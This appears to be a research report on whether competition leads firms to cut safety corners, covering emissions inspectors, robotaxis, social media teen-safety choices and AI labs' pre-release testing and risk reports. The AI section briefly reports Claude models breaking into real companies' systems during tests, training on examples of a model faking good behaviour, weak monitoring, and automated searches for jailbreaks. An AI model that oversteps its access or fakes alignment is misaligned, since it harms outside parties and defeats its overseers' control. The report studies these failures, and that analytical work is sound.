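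The market is unusual because customers whose cars pollute too much would rather get a pass than pay for an expensive repair, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say. Leniency was one of the few ways garages could compete for these customers, because the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most of the garages also sold repairs, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year, so a false pass could protect thousands of dollars of future work.

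Sweden tried to remove these incentives by barring inspection companies from doing repairs and letting them set their own prices. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) still found the same pattern in 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. An earlier version, in *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte, 2018), estimated the effect of one more competitor at 0.43 to 0.86 points. That is several times the New York figure, though the Swedish and New York studies define local markets differently.

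The Swedish study followed the same stations over time. It also used changes in local population to predict the number of competitors, because a garage might choose its location for reasons connected with the pass rate. That helps only if population changes don't affect the pass rate in some other way, and they might, because a growing town could attract people with newer cars. Even so, the pattern has appeared in two countries with very different rules, so it is unlikely to result from local conditions in one of them.

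Like the garages' customers, Volkswagen's buyers didn't bear most of the harm from the pollution, though few of them knew about the software. The parallel with self-driving cars is weaker, because passengers don't want to crash and a buyer can look up a car's crash-test rating. But competition for passengers gives a company less reason to protect people outside the car, such as the woman in Tempe, who was not Uber's customer, and the pedestrian in San Francisco, who was not Cruise's.

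### Did Waymo's caution pay?

Waymo faced the same rivals and moved more slowly. It opened a driverless service to the public in a Phoenix suburb in 2020, 11 years after the project began. The slow pace frustrated some of its engineers. Chris Urmson, who led the project at Google and was worried about Uber, complained that it had stopped playing to win and was "playing to minimize downside", according to Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead*.

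Waymo's published safety record is good. Its researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on estimating how many human crashes go unreported, but only a very large error would erase differences of that size.

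The figures provide little evidence about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

By late 2026, Waymo was far ahead in the United States. The public could use it in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In September it gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, or 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Uber had sold its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the increasingly competitive market as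 one reason.

Waymo, the more careful firm, gained market share, while the hastier Uber and Cruise left. This fits the version of the two-firm game in which a disaster ruins only the firm that caused it. But Waymo also had the advantages of starting years earlier and having a parent company, Alphabet, that could afford to wait for revenue.

Customers also had little to do with the outcome. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash, and California took away Cruise's permits. If regulators had left both companies on the road, it's uncertain whether enough passengers would have switched to Waymo to make its caution profitable. Tesla could keep selling its supervised software after the recalls and the Miami verdict. The reward for caution seems to have depended heavily on regulators' willingness to stop careless competitors.

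Waymo is no longer expanding slowly. Within a week in October 2026, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It plans to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The crash figures up to January 2025 come from a much smaller service and can't be used to judge how safe a 20,000-car service will be. Waymo's market share also doesn't mean it is profitable. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, and in September the company borrowed $5 billion to keep expanding.

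## Did competition for attention weaken safety on social media?

Most social media companies earn their money by showing advertisements, so they lose revenue when a safety measure leads people to use their apps less. Court records from 2025 and 2026 contain many examples of managers rejecting or weakening such measures, especially at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Some of the records mention competitors, but most describe a drop in use that a company without competitors would also have wanted to avoid.

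### Why safety can cost a platform money

A platform's advertising revenue is roughly the time people spend on it, multiplied by the number of ads per hour and the price of each ad. Anything that reduces that time therefore lowers revenue, even for a monopolist. A competitor makes the loss larger if people who leave one app for an evening get used to another.

Suppose a platform earns $10 million a day from teenagers and is considering a limit on night-time use. The limit would cut their use by 3%, costing $300,000 a day, but would save an expected $500,000 a day in lawsuits and lost goodwill among parents. A monopolist would adopt it and gain $200,000 a day. But if a rival app has no limit, some teenagers will go there at night, make friends and start using it during the day too, costing the first platform another $400,000 a day. The platform would then lose $200,000 a day by adopting the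 limit, so competition would lead it to cut this corner. If the limit saved only $100,000 a day, even a monopolist would reject it, and competition would make no difference.

Blaming competition requires evidence that managers expected users to switch to a rival, and that this expectation changed their decision. An internal forecast that a safety measure will reduce use isn't enough on its own.

Competition could also make platforms safer. If parents moved their children to whichever app had a night-time limit, a platform would gain by adopting one first. But parents would have to notice the difference, and a teenager has little use for a safer app if all their friends are on another one.

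### The 2021 disclosures

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied from Facebook, as Meta was then called. The best known was a 2019 slide about Instagram that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that on the other 11 of the survey's 12 issues, girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The survey recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them, which isn't proof of the effect itself.

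Other documents concerned Facebook's 2018 decision to favour posts that attracted comments and shares, which its own researchers warned rewarded outrage. Commenting and posting had been falling before the change, so Facebook had a commercial reason to want more of both. In early 2021 its researchers also reported that the number of American teenagers using the Facebook app had fallen by 13% since 2019, and they projected a further fall of 45% within two years. The disclosures established that Facebook knew about possible harms and was worried about losing teenagers, but they only partly showed how that worry affected particular safety decisions.

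### Safety decisions in the court records

Lawsuits have since revealed much more detail. Hundreds of school districts and state attorneys general are suing the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, as The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) recounts. In *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), lawyers for six of the districts quote extensively from internal files and sworn testimony. The brief presents one side's case and quotes many documents only in fragments. Meta has called such quotations cherry-picked.

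In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims of one district, Breathitt County in Kentucky, before trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider, not that the allegations were true. The brief and the order describe these decisions, among others:

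| Safety measure | Loss of use or revenue | Rival mentioned | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: hide "like" counts by default | Ad revenue down 1%, time spent down 0.29% | None | Shelved in 2020, optional from 2021 |
| Instagram: private accounts for teenagers by default | 2.2% fewer teenagers using it daily after five years | None | Refused in 2020, partly adopted in 2021, extended to all teenagers in 2024 |
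| Instagram: ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Less use, no figure | Unnamed | Temporary ban lifted in 2020 |
| Meta: "Take a Break" reminders on by default | Feared but not tested | None | Launched as an option |
| TikTok: daily limit that teenagers can't bypass | Fewer ads, figures blacked out | None | A 60-minute limit that a passcode overrides |
| Snapchat: no notifications during school hours | Not given | None | Not adopted |
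| YouTube: break reminders on by default | Not given | None | Launched as an option |

The decision on private accounts is the best documented. Meta estimated internally that they would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In August 2020 its policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended the change. Only the growth team opposed it, and Meta didn't launch it that year. The plaintiffs calculate that the delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors, assuming that the daily number stayed the same for a year and that every interaction involved an adult. Even if the harm was much smaller, it could still be serious.

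Meta made its tools optional and hardly anyone turned them on, so it lost little usage. It had predicted that fewer than 1% of teenage users would use Take a Break, and the adoption rate was 0.45%. About 3.5% of young Instagram users chose to hide like counts between January 2023 and March 2025.

In the passages that the plaintiffs quote about these three measures, Meta's staff discuss growth, time and revenue without naming a competitor. This is only weak evidence that they weren't thinking of one, because the school districts have to prove that Meta was careless, not that it was worried about TikTok, and so their lawyers had little reason to look for remarks about rivals.

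### Where rivals do appear

Meta's decision about beauty filters fits the switching mechanism more closely. In October 2019 it temporarily banned filters that changed faces in ways that would otherwise require surgery. A large majority of the 18 experts it then consulted recommended keeping the ban because of the filters' effect on body image. Meta lifted the ban in May 2020, but chose not to promote the filters. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" as a key consideration, because "any restriction is likely to reduce engagement if people go elsewhere". A former employee testified that a ban "would have felt like a competitive loss". One senior executive, whose daughter had been in hospital partly because of body dysmorphia, told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that lifting the ban was the wrong decision.

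Rivalry also seems to have made Meta release new products sooner. When TikTok began drawing American teenagers away, Meta staff called this an existential threat, and the company responded in August 2020 with Reels, a similar feed of short videos. A witness testified to "clear market competitive motivations to build that product fast". According to testimony the plaintiffs cite, Meta's software for detecting posts about suicide and self-harm worked very badly on short videos, and Meta hadn't fixed this when it launched Reels. In the first half of 2021, Meta made more than 100 further changes to Reels, and 17 of them made some aspect of safety worse by Meta's own measures.

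Facebook Live, which lets people broadcast live video, has a similar history. Zuckerberg ordered an intensive push to launch it in early 2016, when staff thought the company was behind in video and among teenagers. People soon used it to broadcast suicides. A former vice-president testified that releasing it was a "growth imperative" and the company had not slowed down to think through how people might misuse it.

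Reels is the strongest example of corner-cutting in these records because it combines a named rival, a rush and a known safety gap. But it isn't certain what Meta would have done without TikTok. It might have taken longer and fixed the software, or never built Reels.

In other cases Meta did less than its rivals, which is hard to blame on competition. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and wellbeing at Instagram, testified that in March 2020 the app had no specific option for reporting child sexual abuse material, although most platforms did. When she raised this, colleagues told her that the option would take too much work to build and would produce more reports to review. The cost of staff is a likelier motive than pressure from rivals that already offered the option.

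### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

TikTok's managers set the largest drop in use that they would accept from screen-time tools. The figure is blacked out in the plaintiffs' brief. An internal document described the tools' aim: "Our goal is not to reduce time spent". The tools were meant to improve TikTok's reputation so that more people would use it and keep using it. In late 2022, its safety team proposed a daily limit that teenagers couldn't turn off. The government relations team wanted to reduce political pressure quickly and preferred a limit that teenagers could turn off. TikTok launched that version in 2023.

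TikTok had found that the belief that the app was addictive was what put users off most, according to a 2021 document listed in the Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026). So TikTok had a competitive reason to look safer. But users can't easily tell whether a screen-time tool works, so a company can win them back with one that hardly changes how long they spend on the app.

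The evidence about Snap and YouTube reveals less about motive. The District Court noted that Snap, which owns Snapchat, considered letting teenagers silence notifications during school and letting users pause their accounts, but did neither. The court didn't cite a forecast of lost use or a rival in either case. At YouTube, a 2018 presentation concluded that limiting autoplay at night could help people sleep. In a 2021 presentation on the same subject, staff asked how they were measuring wellbeing and answered, "we're not?" A company that doesn't measure wellbeing can't know how much of it is being lost for extra viewing, but competition is only one possible reason for not measuring it.

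### What the juries decided

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported. All four companies settled with Breathitt County for a combined $27 million, according to Particle News' *Internal files show platforms targeted students in class to drive engagement*, a summary of a New York Times investigation.

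The Los Angeles jury decided whether the companies had designed their services to be addictive and had harmed one person. It didn't have to decide how social media affects teenagers in general, which researchers still dispute, or whether the companies would have designed their services differently with fewer competitors.

### Counting safety staff

In January 2024, Meta and TikTok each told the US Senate that about 40,000 people worked on safety for them. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,300. The numbers aren't comparable, because the companies differ in size and in which contractors and jobs they count.

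The change at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 is easier to interpret because the company gave Australia's online safety regulator figures for before and after the purchase.

| | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |

This is a large cut in safety investment, but it is weak evidence about the effect of competition, because Twitter had much the same rivals just before and just after the sale. But the new owner had different views on moderation and had borrowed about $13 billion for the purchase. Musk also said he had reduced the whole workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80%, so safety engineers lost their jobs at about the same rate as other staff. Many advertisers then stopped or reduced their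 spending, partly because they didn't want their ads next to offensive posts, so the cuts lost Twitter some revenue.

### Did Facebook have too little competition?

Some critics think Facebook's problem was a lack of rivals. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan, a lawyer and former advertising executive, argued that Facebook won its early users partly by promising more privacy than MySpace, then the largest social network. While it had serious competitors, public anger could force it to retreat. In 2007, for example, it launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. After protests, Facebook let users turn Beacon off and eventually closed it. By 2014 most of those competitors had gone, and Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to target ads, after earlier saying it would not. Srinivasan compared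 this loss of privacy to a monopolist raising prices.

In 2011, competition seems to have protected Facebook's users, at least briefly. Facebook was planning to remove some privacy controls, and Google had just launched a rival network, Google+. According to a complaint that US states later filed, an executive suggested waiting until people stopped comparing the two services. Some studies of hospitals and airlines have also found that competition improved quality.

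The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook in December 2020, arguing that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competing with them. Since the apps are free, the FTC said that the harm to users was lower quality, including more ads and less privacy. Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, testified at the 2025 trial that Mark Zuckerberg had held back staff and resources from Instagram after buying it because he saw it as a threat to Facebook.

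Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that this no longer described how people used Meta's apps. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Much of the rest went to videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. People also switched between the apps, and use of Facebook and Instagram rose when TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025. With TikTok in the market, the FTC couldn't show that Meta had a monopoly. Boasberg also found its evidence of declining quality unpersuasive. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

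The ruling concerned whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, so it doesn't refute Srinivasan's account of the years before TikTok. But a lack of rivals is a poor explanation for the more recent decisions about teenagers, because Meta refused private accounts and lifted the filter ban in 2020, while TikTok was growing fast. Meta's defence in the antitrust case also helps the school districts. Meta argued that it had to build Reels because TikTok was taking its users, and the districts say this is why it launched Reels too soon.

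### Rivalry or advertising?

The advertising model probably explains more of these decisions than rivalry does. By 2014, years before TikTok reached the United States, Meta was already setting targets for how much time people spent on its platforms. The documents about default settings are mostly about how much less people would use the product as a direct result of a change. A monopoly funded by advertising would have had most of the same forecasts and much the same reason to refuse the changes. Rivalry appears to have mattered more when Meta was launching something new or considering whether to ban something users could find elsewhere.

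If fear of rivals was a major obstacle to safety changes, platforms should have been more willing to accept a loss when their rivals accepted it too, and to some extent they were. In January 2021 TikTok made the accounts of users under 16 private by default. In March Meta's leadership, which had refused the same change the year before, approved a weaker version for new users under 16. In August YouTube turned autoplay off and break reminders on by default for users aged 13 to 17. But these changes may also reflect a new British code on children's data, which all three companies had to comply with by September 2021 and which would have applied to a monopolist too. One Meta employee complained that the change to private accounts was about looking good to regulators.

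Legal pressure also led companies to act on safety when their rivals weren't obviously doing so. According to the plaintiffs, Meta built an age-verification tool after Arkansas passed a law requiring one, then paused it when the law changed. TikTok deleted more than 21 million underage accounts in three months of 2024, while facing a possible ban in the United States.

The plaintiffs also compare TikTok with Douyin, its Chinese version, which ByteDance also owns. From 2021 Douyin limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., despite competing with Kuaishou, another large short-video app. The Chinese government had pressed the whole industry to restrict children's use, so Douyin had less reason to fear that children would switch to a competitor.

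The size of the switching effect is unknown. The evidence in the FTC case covered where people go when an app disappears altogether, and none of the forecasts in the table separates the hours teenagers would have spent on a rival app from the hours they would have spent asleep.

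## Have AI companies cut safety work because of their rivals?

In a few cases, AI companies seem to have cut safety work because of a rival. The best evidence comes from products they rushed out to respond to or upstage a competitor's. Companies have also published safety documents late, broken a promise to provide a large amount of computing power, and missed faults in their own safeguards, but rivalry is only one possible reason for these failures. Meanwhile, the leading labs have increased their total safety effort, and some have delayed or restricted their strongest models.

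### Testing time before release

Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the clearest examples of an AI company reacting to a rival. Google had built chatbots but kept them from the public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal Google presentation with proposals to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI, and to approve products faster. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled her team's assessment that Bard wasn't ready. She said she had passed the concerns to senior executives, who chose a limited, experimental release.

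Google knew about chatbots' flaws both before and after ChatGPT appeared, so this roughly compares the same firm with and without a close rival. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would accept a chatbot that makes mistakes, and Google might have become bolder for that reason alone.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference, and it came out the day before. People familiar with the project told the Journal that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but accepted that the launch had been stressful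 for staff. This is the strongest case of corner-cutting at OpenAI, because the launch date depended on a rival's event and not on the state of the tests, though nobody outside the company knows how much longer it would have tested without Google.

In April 2025, just before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, eight people told the Financial Times that the company had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, with fewer resources than before (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

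Automation can save time without weakening a test that puts thousands of fixed questions to a model. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to ask about. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. OpenAI had also learned from GPT-4 what to look for, which should have made later tests quicker. But neither automation nor experience explains why testers felt they had too few resources. Rivalry was probably part of the reason, though the evidence about OpenAI's motives comes from anonymous sources.

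### Do outside testers get less time?

The time that outside testers get is easier to check than the time companies spend on their own tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release and got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the other times in this table from testers' reports and company documents.

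| Model | Month of release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | One week |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Seven days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
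| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

These times are short, but they don't show a steady decline. OpenAI gave METR four times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5, although it had strong rivals throughout 2025. The times also measure different periods, since some run from first access to release and others cover only the days of active testing.

Two companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. The Chinese lab Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests. OpenAI said outside testers finished their work only after many of its own teams had started using the model. A lab that uses its newest model to speed up its research has a competitive reason not to wait for outside tests, but OpenAI didn't say why it hadn't waited.

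By 2026, testers' limited resources sometimes held back safety testing. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks, so a few more days of testing with the same ones would have helped little.

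Testing has also grown in ways that the number of days spent on it doesn't show. OpenAI described its tests of the safeguards on GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, as more intensive than for any earlier model. It used more than 700,000 hours of chip time (equivalent to 1,000 chips running for 29 days) to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. For the same family of models, METR (2026) got access to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw reasoning, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

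OpenAI's claim about automation is therefore more convincing for 2026 than for 2025, when testers complained of a lack of resources. But automated searches work best on known kinds of failure, and may not replace months of open-ended exploration.

### Late and missing safety documents

Labs usually publish a "model card" or "system card" with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. In 2025 several were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling the release experimental, and published a short card 22 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety policy.

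Rivalry doesn't explain these gaps well. Writing up the tests takes days or weeks, and a company can do much of it while the tests are running, so the delay would matter only in an extremely close race. A missing card more likely means the company gave the document a low priority or had few tests to describe. xAI's main competitors faced the same market and generally published cards for their flagship models, if sometimes late.

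Some omissions look more like carelessness. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and had not mentioned this in the model card. The omission saved hardly any time.

Rivalry has a more direct effect on how much detail companies publish. In late 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company explained that the material was confidential and might help other developers move faster. It may have wanted to protect its lead, to avoid speeding up the whole industry, or both, and neither reason would apply if it had no rivals.

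These redactions didn't reduce the amount of testing, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but they made those conclusions harder for others to check. Some secrecy also seems to be a company's choice. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, yet Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major model releases, noted that OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain (Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*).

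### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never come close to receiving the promised share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

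The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a lab has 100 units and promises 20 of them, those 20 are only 2% of the total once it has 1,000. OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of that. It said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had more to do.

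Leike said when he left OpenAI that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", a criticism that Windows Central connected with the later reports of shortened tests. But ChatGPT had become enormously popular, and chips used to serve customers weren't available for research, so even a monopolist would have had to choose between the two. Competition from Google and Anthropic may have made that choice harder, but the public evidence doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of customer demand. OpenAI's leadership was also in turmoil after its board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, so poor management may have played a part.

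More recent figures are scarce. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or projects without giving headcounts. News reports mostly cover departures. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes how several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. But we can't tell from resignations whether a safety team is shrinking without also knowing how many people joined.

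Lack of cash is unlikely to be why the biggest labs leave safety work undone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026. Time, chips and skilled people are scarcer, and labs can also use them to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic used 6% of its computing power for safety, but that figure covers a single week, so it doesn't show a trend.

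Some spending has grown. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation had initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI, and planned to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each, so the amount for safety is uncertain. Stanford HAI concluded that work on responsible AI in general was growing but not keeping pace with deployment.

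### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment. The report raised the estimated risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

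Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

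This review is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's safety work, but it doesn't show what that work would be like without rivals. It was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The gap the researchers found may exist mostly because the problem is hard, since nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a very capable AI isn't hiding its aims. More time might help people develop one, so a race could still make the gap more dangerous.

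Other METR reviews found related weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company in a race has a motive to decide that its models are still below such a threshold. But Anthropic shared the private data that let METR question its judgement, which a company mainly interested in hiding the problem would be unlikely to do.

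### Mistakes

Anthropic's August report disclosed several failures that look more like mistakes than deliberate corner-cutting. One of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also described unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and repeated training on examples, meant for study, of a model faking good behaviour. None of these failures gave Anthropic an obvious advantage over its rivals. Haste makes such mistakes more likely, but so do complicated systems and weak internal checks.

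Several Claude models also broke into real companies' computer systems during safety tests. An outside contractor had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later learned that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

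Meta reported a similar incident after a contractor made the same kind of error (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Poor management explains these incidents better than corner-cutting does, because they happened while the companies were paying for safety tests. A less hurried company might have checked its contractor's set-up, or read the January transcripts before August, but there is no direct evidence that it would have.

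### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Grade in July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
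| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Five of the eight companies with an earlier grade fell or stayed in the D range or below, and only Meta improved. The experts also criticised the leading labs for weakening their promises to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

The three leading labs got the best safety grades, even though they are nearly level and a small delay could lose one of them the lead. If competitive pressure were the main influence on safety, one might expect their grades to be the worst. But they also have more money and attract more public attention, either of which could outweigh the pressure. The smaller companies may face a different pressure, since they must catch up with far fewer staff. The wide range of grades shows that companies have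 a lot of choice despite their rivalry.

But the grades are a poor measure of safety investment. They depend mostly on public documents, so a secretive company can score badly even if it does careful work. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The experts graded each company against an absolute standard and did not try to estimate what it would have done in a less competitive market.

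### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

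The accusation of racing has some support in Anthropic's own words. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company said in its October share filing that its business would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve self-improving AI. Companies tend to stress every threat in such filings because they have to warn investors about what could go wrong. Still, it is unusual for a company to state so plainly that its business depends on keeping up with rivals in a technology it considers dangerous.

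But accusing a company of racing is different from accusing it of cutting safety work, because a company can hurry to build a dangerous technology while spending heavily on safety. The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust Anthropic but doesn't measure changes in its safety spending. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That is a reason to judge the accusation by its evidence, though it doesn't make the accusation wrong.

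Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October. He argued that a company at the frontier has much more power to raise the whole industry's standards, and that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweighed the faults a critic had listed. His examples included strict filters against biological weapons and the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He accepted that the company could have handled some matters better, including a letter to Congress that played down the hacking incidents. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been costly but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

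### Products that companies held back

Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model is the best example of a leading lab accepting a commercial cost for safety. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic restricted access to it and waited until June 2026 to release Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

The delay was probably less risky for Anthropic than for most companies. Mowshowitz judged that even OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 fell short of Mythos. Anthropic therefore lost sales but not its lead, which fits the theoretical result that a firm far ahead is under less pressure. A public release could also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and government action. Anthropic might not have waited if OpenAI had been about to release an equally powerful model.

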